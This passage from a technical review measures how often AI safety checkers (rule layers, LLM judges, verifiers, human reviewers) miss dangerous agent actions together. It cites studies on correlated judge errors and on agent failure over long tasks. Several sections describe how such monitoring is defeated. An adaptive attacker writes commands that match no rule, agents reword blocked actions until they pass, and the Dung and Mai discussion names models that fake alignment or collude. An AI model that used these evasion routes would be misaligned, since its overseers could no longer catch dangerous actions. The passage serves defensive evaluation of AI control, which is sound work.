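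The experiment could reject independence because it had a million cases with known answers. Confirming independence between very reliable components is much harder. If two checkers each missed one dangerous action in a thousand and failed independently, they would both miss one in a million, and a tester would need several million dangerous actions to check that rate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software with extremely low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

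### One rule layer and four LLM judges

Yang ran the same kind of test on checkers for agent actions. The rule layer and four judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) each gave a verdict on all 1,119 actions, so their misses can be compared action by action. Two pairs show the main result:

| Pair | Misses by each, of 560 | Shared misses predicted by independence | Actual shared misses | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
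| Two judges | 59 and 59 | 6.2 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) | 0.43 |
| Rule layer and judge | 75 and 59 | 7.9 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) | −0.02 |

The same result is easier to see in conditional miss rates, which follow from the chain rule. One judge missed 10.5% of all dangerous actions, but 49% of those that the other judge had missed. The rule layer missed 13% of all dangerous actions and 12% of those that the judge had missed, so it was about as likely to miss an action whether or not the judge had missed it.

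To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with a miss rate of *g*, that would produce the observed joint miss rate, where *g* is the geometric mean of the pair's individual miss rates. It equals ln(joint miss rate)/ln(*g*), which for the two judges is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or 1.3. Two independent checkers would score 2, while two with equal miss rates that always failed together would score 1. The minimum is a little higher when the miss rates differ.

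#### Two ways of scoring escalations

Yang calculated everything twice, counting "review" verdicts on dangerous actions first as catches (primary scoring) and then as misses (strict scoring). With primary scoring, pairs of judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.80 to 2.13. With strict scoring, the ranges were 1.22 to 1.44 and 1.86 to 2.09.

The choice of scoring matters most for GPT-5.5, the judge that answered "review" 47 times. Together, GPT-5.5 and the Haiku judge let through 6 dangerous actions (1.1%) under primary scoring and 31 (5.5%) under strict scoring. Adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges appeared to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but 8 of those were escalations. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the scoring, and in each case counting escalations as catches favoured the judge that escalated most.

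The four judges also tend to miss the same actions. If their errors were independent, multiplying their miss rates under strict scoring would give a joint miss rate of 0.03%, or fewer than one of the 560 actions. All four actually missed the same 19 actions (3.4%). The rule layer caught 17 of those 19.

#### How far the result extends

Seven joint misses are too few to establish that the rule layer and the judge are independent. The 95% interval for their joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang planned a formal test of whether the association was weak enough to ignore, but no rule-and-judge pair passed, mostly because the data were too sparse. Yang concludes only that no correlation was detected. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026), a research agenda for agents that work with databases, lists as an open question whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough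 for several of them to provide real assurance.

The actions also came from the project that built the rule layer. Its developers had tuned the rules on some of these actions and added rules after seeing others. Yang therefore ran the rule layer and three judges on dangerous shell scripts from another team's collection, RedCode-Exec. Of the 558 scripts that all three judges rated, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407.

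On a scale where 0 means the misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rule-and-judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 under strict scoring, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so a judge's misses still overlapped less with the rule layer's than with another judge's, but they were far from independent of the rule layer's. Most of the extra overlap was associated with item difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

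None of these tests included an adversary who adapts to the checkers. An attacker who knows the rules can write commands that match none of them. The rule layer misses all such commands, so the joint miss rate rises from 1.3% to the judge's own 10.5%, or higher if the new wording also helps to fool the judge. A φ measured on ordinary test items therefore doesn't show how often the checkers would fail together against someone searching for items that they all miss.

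Yang cites one earlier study that did use an adaptive attacker, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* by Alotaibi and colleagues (2026). It tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and found φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs of defences it could measure. Those defences all depended on the same underlying model, so the attacker was probably not the only reason they tended to fail together.

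### Nine judges worth about two votes

Panels of judges are meant to reduce error by combining models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

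The average φ between judges was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey sampling, where *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average φ:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)·φ̄) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/φ̄, which is about 2.6. However many judges of this kind an organisation added, it would never get the equivalent of three independent ones. (Effective votes and Yang's equivalent layers measure different things. One concerns the reliability of a vote, and the other how often every checker misses.)

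Kohli estimated how much the overlap reduced accuracy by simulating a panel whose judges voted independently. The simulation used each judge's pattern of errors, meaning how often it gave each answer when a given answer was correct. Kohli measured these patterns separately for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%.

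The best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two similar data sets. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, the best single judge scored 95.5% and the panel scored 92.7%.

The errors clustered, as the difficulty model predicts. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so agreement among nine models was much weaker evidence than it appeared. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average φ to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

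#### Simulation as a null model

Kohli's simulation is a sound use of the method, even though its assumption of independence is false. It serves as a null model, showing what would happen if the assumption were true so that real votes can be used to test it. The useful finding is the 22-point gap between the simulated and real results, since the simulated 94% has no value as a forecast. Most simulations of safety architectures produce only a figure like the 94%, because they include no real votes for comparison.

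Kohli also used a simpler null model, shuffling each judge's actual errors at random among items of similar difficulty. This keeps each judge's error rate but breaks any link between the judges beyond shared item difficulty. Across 10,000 shuffles, φ averaged 0.06 and never reached the observed 0.39. Anyone who has kept item-by-item verdicts can run this test in a few lines of code.

#### Difficulty and diversity

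Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap. But the items that divide people are not necessarily the ones that mislead language models. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other checkers missed it, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on which checkers were counted and how escalations were scored. Neither study can show how much of the remainder comes from shared training or some other common cause. An estimate of the joint miss rate depends on the total overlap, whatever its causes.

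Using judges from different companies made little difference in either study. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Yang found the same pattern with newer models. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model were together worth only 1.26 layers under strict scoring.

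Two larger studies support the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. Kohli reports that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. According to Yang, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models are worse at overseeing models whose errors they share.

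### When a study claims only to rank designs

Researchers sometimes defend assumed-rate simulations as a way to find out which design is better, even if the absolute numbers are wrong. The comparison is reliable only if the false assumption distorts the results for every design by about the same amount. Assuming that components fail independently often doesn't meet this condition, because it distorts the results for similar components much more than for dissimilar ones.

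A designer might choose between two architectures. The first has two judges that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. The second has a rule layer that misses 13% and a judge that misses 10%.

| Design | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with φ as in Yang's data |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and judge (10%, 10%) | 1.0% | 4.9% (φ = 0.43) |
| Rule layer and judge (13%, 10%) | 1.3% | 1.3% (φ = 0) |

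If the components fail independently, the two-judge design lets through fewer dangerous actions, because the rule layer is less accurate than a second judge. With realistic correlation, the two judges let through nearly four times as many as the design with the rule layer. A much smaller correlation would also reverse the ranking, since the designs tie when 0.01 + 0.09φ = 0.013, where the correlation φ between the two judges is about 0.033.

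The new ranking also depends on assumptions about correlation and miss rates. If the two judges have a φ of 0.43, the rule layer remains the better partner as long as its φ with the judge is below about 0.35. Its miss rate also has to be low enough. On a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that its rules did not cover, Yang's rule layer missed 53%. At that rate, the rule layer and judge would jointly miss 5.3% even if their errors were independent, and the two judges would again miss slightly less.

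The same problem affects decisions about which component to improve. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud systems that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under strict scoring. A simulation with independent errors would have shown the pack cutting the joint miss rate by a fifth. In the real tests, the pack caught none of the dangerous actions that any group of three judges had let through. The judges had already caught nearly everything it added. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught two or three of the actions that each group had missed.

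A ranking is more trustworthy when the designs contain similar parts. If two judges that each miss 8% replace two that each miss 10%, and φ stays at 0.43, the joint miss rate falls from 4.9% to 3.8%. Assuming independence gives the right order here, though it exaggerates the relative improvement. The researcher still needs a reason to think that φ is about the same in both designs. Without one, the joint miss rate could be anything up to the lower of the two individual rates.

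### The case for weak correlation between people and AI

The evidence so far concerns programs and models. People may differ from language models much more than language models differ from each other, and *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) bases an optimistic argument on this. Radpour objects to the conclusion, drawn from a laboratory safety benchmark, that current models are unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that such a model could still be valuable as a second check on a person, because people miss hazards when they are tired, absorbed in a task or used to cutting corners, and a language model has none of these weaknesses.

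Radpour illustrates the benefit by multiplying miss rates. A person who misses 20% of hazards and a model that misses 30% would both miss 6%. If the person were tired and missed half, both would miss 15%. These rates are assumed, and Radpour did not measure whether the errors coincide.

However, the conclusion does not require complete independence. At a φ of 0.3, the person and the model would both miss 11.5% of hazards, which is still a large improvement on 20%. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support. That is good evidence that such help can work, but the correlation can't be calculated without the AI's error rate when working alone.

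The argument does depend on people staying as careful as they were before. Radpour recognises that the most dangerous errors occur when people defer to the AI uncritically. The chain rule shows how much deference would cancel the benefit. The model misses 30% of hazards. If people go on missing 20% of those, the joint rate is 6%. If they relax because the model raised no alarm, and miss two thirds of them, the joint rate is 20%, the same as for people working without the model. An organisation can measure this effect by planting hazards, provided the model is known to miss them.

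Moreover, the reviewer in the running case is not a second check in Radpour's sense, because the reviewer sees only the actions that the judge escalates. When the judge confidently approves a dangerous action, no human sees it, so people cannot catch the mistake, however much their errors differ from a model's.

Bensalem and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. In their three-layer design, where all three guarantees must hold, they calculate safety with the chain rule:

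P(safe) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given the first two).

Multiplying the first layer's reliability by each later layer's reliability, given that the earlier layers worked, gives the exact probability that all of them work, whether or not they are independent. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the later layers become more reliable than they would be alone. If the first layer is 90% reliable and each of the other two is then 95% reliable, the plan is safe 81% of the time, compared with 73% for three independent layers at 90%.

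In such a design, shared failures help because several failures then fall on the same bad plan. If three layers that each hold 90% of the time always failed together, all three would hold 90% of the time. Shared failures make redundant checkers less reliable, so reassurance about one design does not apply to the other.

The formula also needs conditional rates, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that for LLM agents these cannot be derived on paper. Estimating them is hard too, because each of an agent's steps depends on the previous ones, while standard statistical guarantees assume independent observations. A simulation with assumed rates can use the chain rule, but if its author makes up the conditional rates, the result is no better supported than a product of made-up miss rates.

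### Conditions that defeat several techniques at once

The errors discussed so far coincided on particular items, but whole techniques can also fail together because they depend on the same condition. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this for alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. They begin with an extreme case in which ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together would be 0.0000000001 if the failures were independent, and 0.1 if the techniques always failed in the same conditions.

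The product can be useless even if the truth is not near the second extreme. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques, the probability of joint failure is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times the product.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven possible conditions for failure. These include sudden jumps in AI capability, systems that pretend to be aligned during training, AI systems that collude with each other, and tasks for which checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models:

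- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a model's ratings instead.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor.

According to Dung and Mai, five conditions could defeat all three techniques, and a sixth, collusion, could defeat the two that use AI feedback. A company that used all three would have much less protection than one might expect from three techniques.

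Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, might expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned, but the debaters might collude. Representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, has roughly the opposite strengths. The main weakness the two share, which Dung and Mai find in six of the seven techniques, is that training may generalise dangerously to new situations.

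This analysis rests on theoretical judgement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They do not estimate how likely each condition is, so their comparison cannot supply a value of φ for a simulation. An ordinary test set could not supply one either. If the model being tested had learned to deceive its trainers, that would affect every item in the test. If it had not, no item would show how the techniques perform on a model that had. Testing on more items of the same kind would therefore not reduce the uncertainty about the probability of joint failure.

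Dung and Mai say researchers should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over one that fails less often. If an existing technique fails 10% of the time, adding another that fails 10% of the time in exactly the same conditions leaves the joint failure rate at 10%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 2%.

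## Checking whether an error rate holds in new conditions

A component's error rate depends on the items it examines. The checker in the earlier difficulty example misses 5% of easy dangerous actions and 55% of hard ones, so it misses 10% overall when one dangerous action in ten is hard and 20% when three in ten are. Real rates can shift much further, as with Yang's rule layer, which missed 13% of dangerous actions from its own project but 77% of another team's scripts.

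A simulation can give wrong results even if it uses carefully measured error rates, because those rates may no longer hold when the architecture has a new model to check, longer tasks, an extra component or an opponent who adapts.

### A different model to check

Evaluators often use an LLM judge to decide whether an agent completed its task. They measure the judge's error rates once, on a hand-labelled sample, and then use those rates to correct every agent's score. If the judge accepts a share *m* of failures (its miss rate) and rejects a share *f* of successes (its false-alarm rate), an agent with true success rate θ gets a judged success rate of p = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)m. Solving for θ gives the correction:

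θ = (p − m)/(1 − f − m).

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show what happens when agents differ in how they succeed and fail. The judge reads a trajectory, the record of an agent's steps, and its errors may depend on the trajectory's length or the kind of failure. Let f₀ and m₀ be the rates in the labelled sample, and fₐ and mₐ the judge's rates on a new agent. With unlimited data, the corrected score still differs from the truth by

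[θ(f₀ − fₐ) + (1 − θ)(mₐ − m₀)]/(1 − f₀ − m₀).

Suppose both of the judge's error rates are 10% in the labelled sample. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and those rates hold for it, so its corrected score is 60%. Agent B succeeds on 55%, but its failures look more convincing and the judge misses 25% of them. B's corrected score is 63.4%, which wrongly puts it ahead of A. Taking the majority verdict of several calls to the judge does not always fix this, because voting makes errors more likely on items that the judge usually gets wrong.

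The formula holds mathematically if the judge treats identical trajectories alike whichever agent produced them. The size of the error in practice is less certain, because the main experiments by Ameur and colleagues are partly simulated. In their benchmark of four semi-synthetic agents, the fixed correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never gave the right ranking in 250 repetitions, but those figures depend on how the researchers constructed the agents.

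The paper takes its figures for real judges from an earlier analysis, without rerunning it, of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three judges wrongly rejected 12% to 16% of successful runs in the shortest third and 52% to 82% in the longest third. Longer runs may also differ in other ways, so this does not show that length caused the errors.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives more direct evidence from 17 models' answers to HumanEval, a set of programming problems with fixed tests. A larger set of tests showed which programs were really correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This miss rate was higher for more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across all 17. Ten models showed the same pattern on another set of problems.

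A likely reason is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so tests miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain. A stronger model could then deliver more undetected errors while making fewer errors overall. If a weak model gets 90% of programs wrong and the tests pass 1.5% of those, 1.4% of all its programs are wrong but accepted. If a strong model gets only 10% wrong and the tests pass 31% of those, the figure is 3.1%. The 90% and 10% are invented for illustration. The models in this comparison are now old, so a designer should not reuse the 31%. But someone who measured a rule layer on last year's agent has reason to expect a higher miss rate on this year's.

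Checkers that give scores are easier to adjust than fixed pass/fail tests, because they have a passing score that can be reset. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which score answers, to compare two Llama models' answers to mathematics problems. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 reward models let through more wrong answers from the larger Llama model than from the smaller one. Iyengar then reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With the new passing scores, only 9 of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the larger model, about what chance would give.

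### Longer tasks

If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the others, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. This assumes the rate is the same for every task. Suppose instead that the agent never fails on half the tasks and has a 2% chance of failing at each step on the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but the probability of completing 100 steps is (1 + 0.98^100)/2, or 57%.

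| Steps | Every task at 1% | Half at 0%, half at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% |

These two agents would perform almost identically in a test on ten-step tasks. In the mixed case, 88% of the runs that survive 100 steps are on error-free tasks, so only about 0.2% of surviving runs fail at the next step. Someone who looked only at the pooled runs might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, although its error rate on each task never changed.

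The same arithmetic applies to a safety architecture. With a joint miss rate of 1% on every dangerous action, an agent that proposes 100 such actions gets at least one past the safeguards in 63% of runs. With the mixed rates, this happens in 43% of runs.

#### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the constant-rate model to data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, its half-life, then its success rate on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

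The model predicts that the task length an agent can manage with 80% success is 0.32 times its half-life, the length it can manage with 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction given the noise, and presented the model as a rough regularity in one set of tasks.

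In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind after a reanalysis fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Its success rate is 0.5^((t/h)^k), where *t* is the task length and *h* is the half-life. A *k* of 1 gives the constant-rate model, and a *k* below 1 would mean the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The estimates of *k* for AI agents were mostly about 0.6. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data about equally well. The table compares all three models for an agent with a 59-minute half-life, using a log-logistic curve that also matches the 15-minute figure.

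| Curve | Task length for 80% success | Task length for 99% success | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 19 minutes | 51 seconds | 0.4% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
| Log-logistic | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 11% |

The curves agree at 59 minutes and differ greatly elsewhere. Ord calls the task lengths for 99% reliability "deeply uncertain", but safety studies usually need rates in that range.

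#### Whether the failure rate really falls

Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves alone cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task. A Weibull curve with *k* below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, if the rates differ enough between tasks. It could even come from tasks with rising failure rates.

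Running each task twice helps separate differences between tasks from a failure rate that rises within them. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a 100-step task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 200-step task succeeds. In the mixed example, both chances are 51%. Squaring the 57% success rate would give 32%, because it ignores the differences between tasks. If two 100-step runs both succeed more often than one 200-step run does, the failure rate is rising within tasks.

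Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling rate. Estimates based on pairs of runs from different batches suggested a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of the five that could be tested in its newer data. The result depended on the choice of tasks. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer data showed a clear rise.

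These estimates also assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones, equivalent to error rates of 0.6% and 1.4% per step. With a second model and chains of 48 and 96 steps, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer chains.

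The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. This shows that the error rate per step can depend on the length of the whole task, but two small models and one artificial task are not enough to show how much this matters for agents doing real work.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks and reached a partly different conclusion. A constant-rate curve fitted best of three candidates in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so the constant-rate curve misdescribed the mechanism even though it usually fitted best. In a task that required following a chain of links with a tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with 16 links, but it succeeded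 in only 13%.

Mittal also projects 42% success on 8-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but multiplying 0.61 across eight steps gives about 2%. The higher figure could come from projecting success for each model and task separately and then averaging the results, since the most reliable combinations would raise the average. A projection can therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher averages before or after multiplying.

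How much performance declines on longer tasks also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. As tasks got longer, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A rate of decline taken from one of these domains would be badly wrong for the other.

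### Where errors enter and how they spread

The constant-rate model stops at the first error. Agents usually carry on, and what they do next affects how much work the checkers have.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 coding-agent runs and found that failures typically began in the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was impossible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from its main collection, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run.

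Early errors can be consistent with a constant error rate. If an agent errs at 10% of steps and its runs last 33 steps, the median first error in a failed run comes at step 7, about a fifth of the way through. Wang and colleagues' findings on what happened after the error are more informative. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. A simulation that assumes every detected error is corrected would greatly overestimate how often such systems recover from errors. These figures come from a language model's annotations, and the study did not check agreement between human annotators. The model placed the error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs.

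Experiments that insert errors give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one changed and one unchanged run, the share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. The rise was 44.7 points in the pairs where the changed run had no failed tool calls.

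A panel of three LLM judges put the overall rise at only 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a task description that did not contain the correct values. A researcher who relied on their estimate would have built a simulation in which early errors hardly spread.

An agent's own mistakes can also cause more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became on later turns. This happened even with larger models, but largely not with models that reasoned before answering, so the effect may be weaker in current agents. Removing errors as they occur can also keep them from building up, and one system completed a million-step task by voting on every step.

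This kind of dependence can leave the success curve unchanged while greatly increasing the number of errors. Suppose an agent proposes dangerous actions at 1% of steps until the first one, and at 10% of steps after that. It has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without proposing one, the same as under a constant 1% rate. But the average number of dangerous actions per run is 4.3 instead of 1. In the running case, the rule layer, the judge and the human reviewer would all receive over four times as many dangerous actions.

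### A component that changes the others

Adding a checker can change what an agent does, because the agent responds when the checker blocks an action. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. It compared an agent that acted directly with one that had a planner and a verifier. The verifier was a model that checked each proposed action against the company's rules. When it rejected an action, the agent could revise it. The same language model filled every role.

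Sah and colleagues counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule along the way. The table gives percentages of all conversations, first without the verifier and then with it.

| Model and setting | All successes | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 → 23.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 22.7 → 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 → 21.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 21.2 → 20.9 |
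| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 → 25.3 | 0.7 → 4.7 | 28.0 → 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 → 5.5 | 2.6 → 2.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |

In the shop setting with GPT-OSS-20B, the reported interception rate for rule-breaking proposals was 94.1%. Multiplying the original unsafe success rate of 21.2% by the remaining 5.9% would predict a new rate of about 1.3%, but the actual rate was 20.9%. Only GLM-4-9B in the airline setting showed a noticeable improvement, and its overall success rate fell by about three points, which is within the noise. The added planning and checking also doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens the agents used.

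Part of the discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of a violation. An audit of finished conversations found invented customer or order details in 93.7% of those between GPT-OSS-20B and the shop. With the verifier in place, at most 157 of 345 such conversations (46%) included a blocked action. The verifier must therefore have missed many violations that the audit counted, so its 94.1% figure cannot apply to all of them.

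Retries can also weaken a checker. If a judge misses 10% of dangerous actions and the agent rewords a blocked action up to twice, the action gets through 27% of the time, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Sah and colleagues let the third attempt through even if the verifier rejected it. But agents reached that limit in only 28 conversations, so this rule explains little of their result.

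After an intervention, agents completed the task in 6% to 24% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. This is partly because the agents were weak, since they succeeded in only 21.3% of conversations even without rejections or tool errors. Both models are small, and stronger agents might revise their actions more successfully. A simulation of such a system still needs a rate for what the agent does after a block, and testing the verifier alone cannot provide it.

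Error rates measured on a fixed set of cases also don't give an upper limit on how often an attacker who adapts to the checks will succeed.

### Re-measuring and correcting the rates

Researchers can often still use measured error rates by adjusting them or measuring them again, but each method works only under certain conditions.

The easiest correction is to measure a checker's error rate separately for each kind of item and then weight the rates by the new mix. In the opening example, this gives a miss rate of 20% from rates of 5% and 55%. The method works if the checker's rate on each kind of item stays the same and the original test included every kind that now occurs. If a fifth of the new actions are of an untested kind, and the checker misses 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

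Finer categories make the first condition more plausible but the second harder to meet. Ameur and colleagues simulated a case with 48 categories of trajectory. With 600 labelled examples, only 21% of the new agent's trajectories belonged to categories with enough labels. With 4,800 examples, the share was 80%, but the corrected success rate was still off by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

A single average error rate can mislead even when the mix has not changed. Iyengar used a small labelled sample to predict the benefit of asking nine LLM judges instead of one about answers to difficult science questions. With 64 candidate answers per question, the actual gain was 4.8 percentage points. A calculation using the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points because it did not account for how their accuracy varied with question difficulty. Using each sampled question's own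 error rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points.

Rankings can again be more reliable than absolute figures. When Iyengar chose among ways of generating programs, the largest error in predicted success averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget. But the chosen option was on average within about 1.2 points of the best, because most of the error was common to all the options. Iyengar had tested the same models and checker on similar problems. The ranking of agents A and B in the example would not have this protection, because the judges' error affected only one of them.

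Ameur and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the new agent's runs by hand. The evaluator first predicts the outcome of every run, using the judge's verdict and other information. For each run in the sample, the evaluator adds to the prediction the difference between the true outcome and the prediction, divided by the probability of selecting that run. The average over all runs is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In the simulation with 48 kinds of trajectory, checking 12% of runs reduced the average error to about 2 percentage points.

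An audit works only if it selects runs at random, with known probabilities, and gives every kind of run some chance of selection. The agent and its mix of tasks must also stay the same during the audit. Evaluators who keep checking the results and stop when they look decisive need wider confidence intervals. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals stayed correct throughout only 53.5% of audits monitored this way.

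The human labels must also be correct, and annotators can agree and still be wrong. In Gurram's study, three annotators agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from an automatic check in 18 cases. The tools' actual outputs supported the automatic check in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. The annotators, like the LLM judges, had seen only descriptions of the tasks.

A random audit can estimate a success rate well, but it is poor at estimating a miss rate on rare dangers. In the earlier example of one miss per million actions, auditing 12% of the actions would mean labeling 120,000 of them, and the sample would probably not include the miss. Testing with planted dangerous actions is more practical, provided that they resemble the ones the new model would produce.

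For longer tasks, Zhao recommends using short and long tasks that begin in the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. This shows whether the early steps are harder in the long tasks than in the short ones. When components react to each other, someone has to run them together and count what takes effect, rather than only measuring each one again separately.

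## Comparing the prediction with the same architecture run on real models

Researchers rarely publish a prediction for a safety architecture and then run the same architecture on real models. The few who have done so report results ranging from agreement within a tenth of a percentage point to complete failure. Close agreement needs checking too, because errors in a prediction's inputs can cancel each other out.

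### Judges that vote until a response passes

The fullest example is Watts and Sokol's August 2026 workshop paper, *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their architecture, one model drafts a response and *n* copies of an LLM judge each vote on it without seeing the others' votes. If at least *k* judges approve, the program releases the response. Otherwise the program discards it, the model writes a new draft, and the judges vote again.

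If the votes on a draft are independent and each judge approves it with probability *a*, the draft passes with probability

P(a) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) · a^i · (1 − a)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* judges from *n*. Let *b* be the share of drafts that are bad, and let a_bad and a_good be the judges' average approval rates for bad and good drafts. The share of released responses that are bad is then

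failure rate = b·P(a_bad) / [b·P(a_bad) + (1 − b)·P(a_good)].

The denominator is the share of all drafts that pass. Dividing 1 + n·c by this share gives the average cost of a released response, where *c* is the cost of one vote and both costs are measured relative to the cost of one draft.

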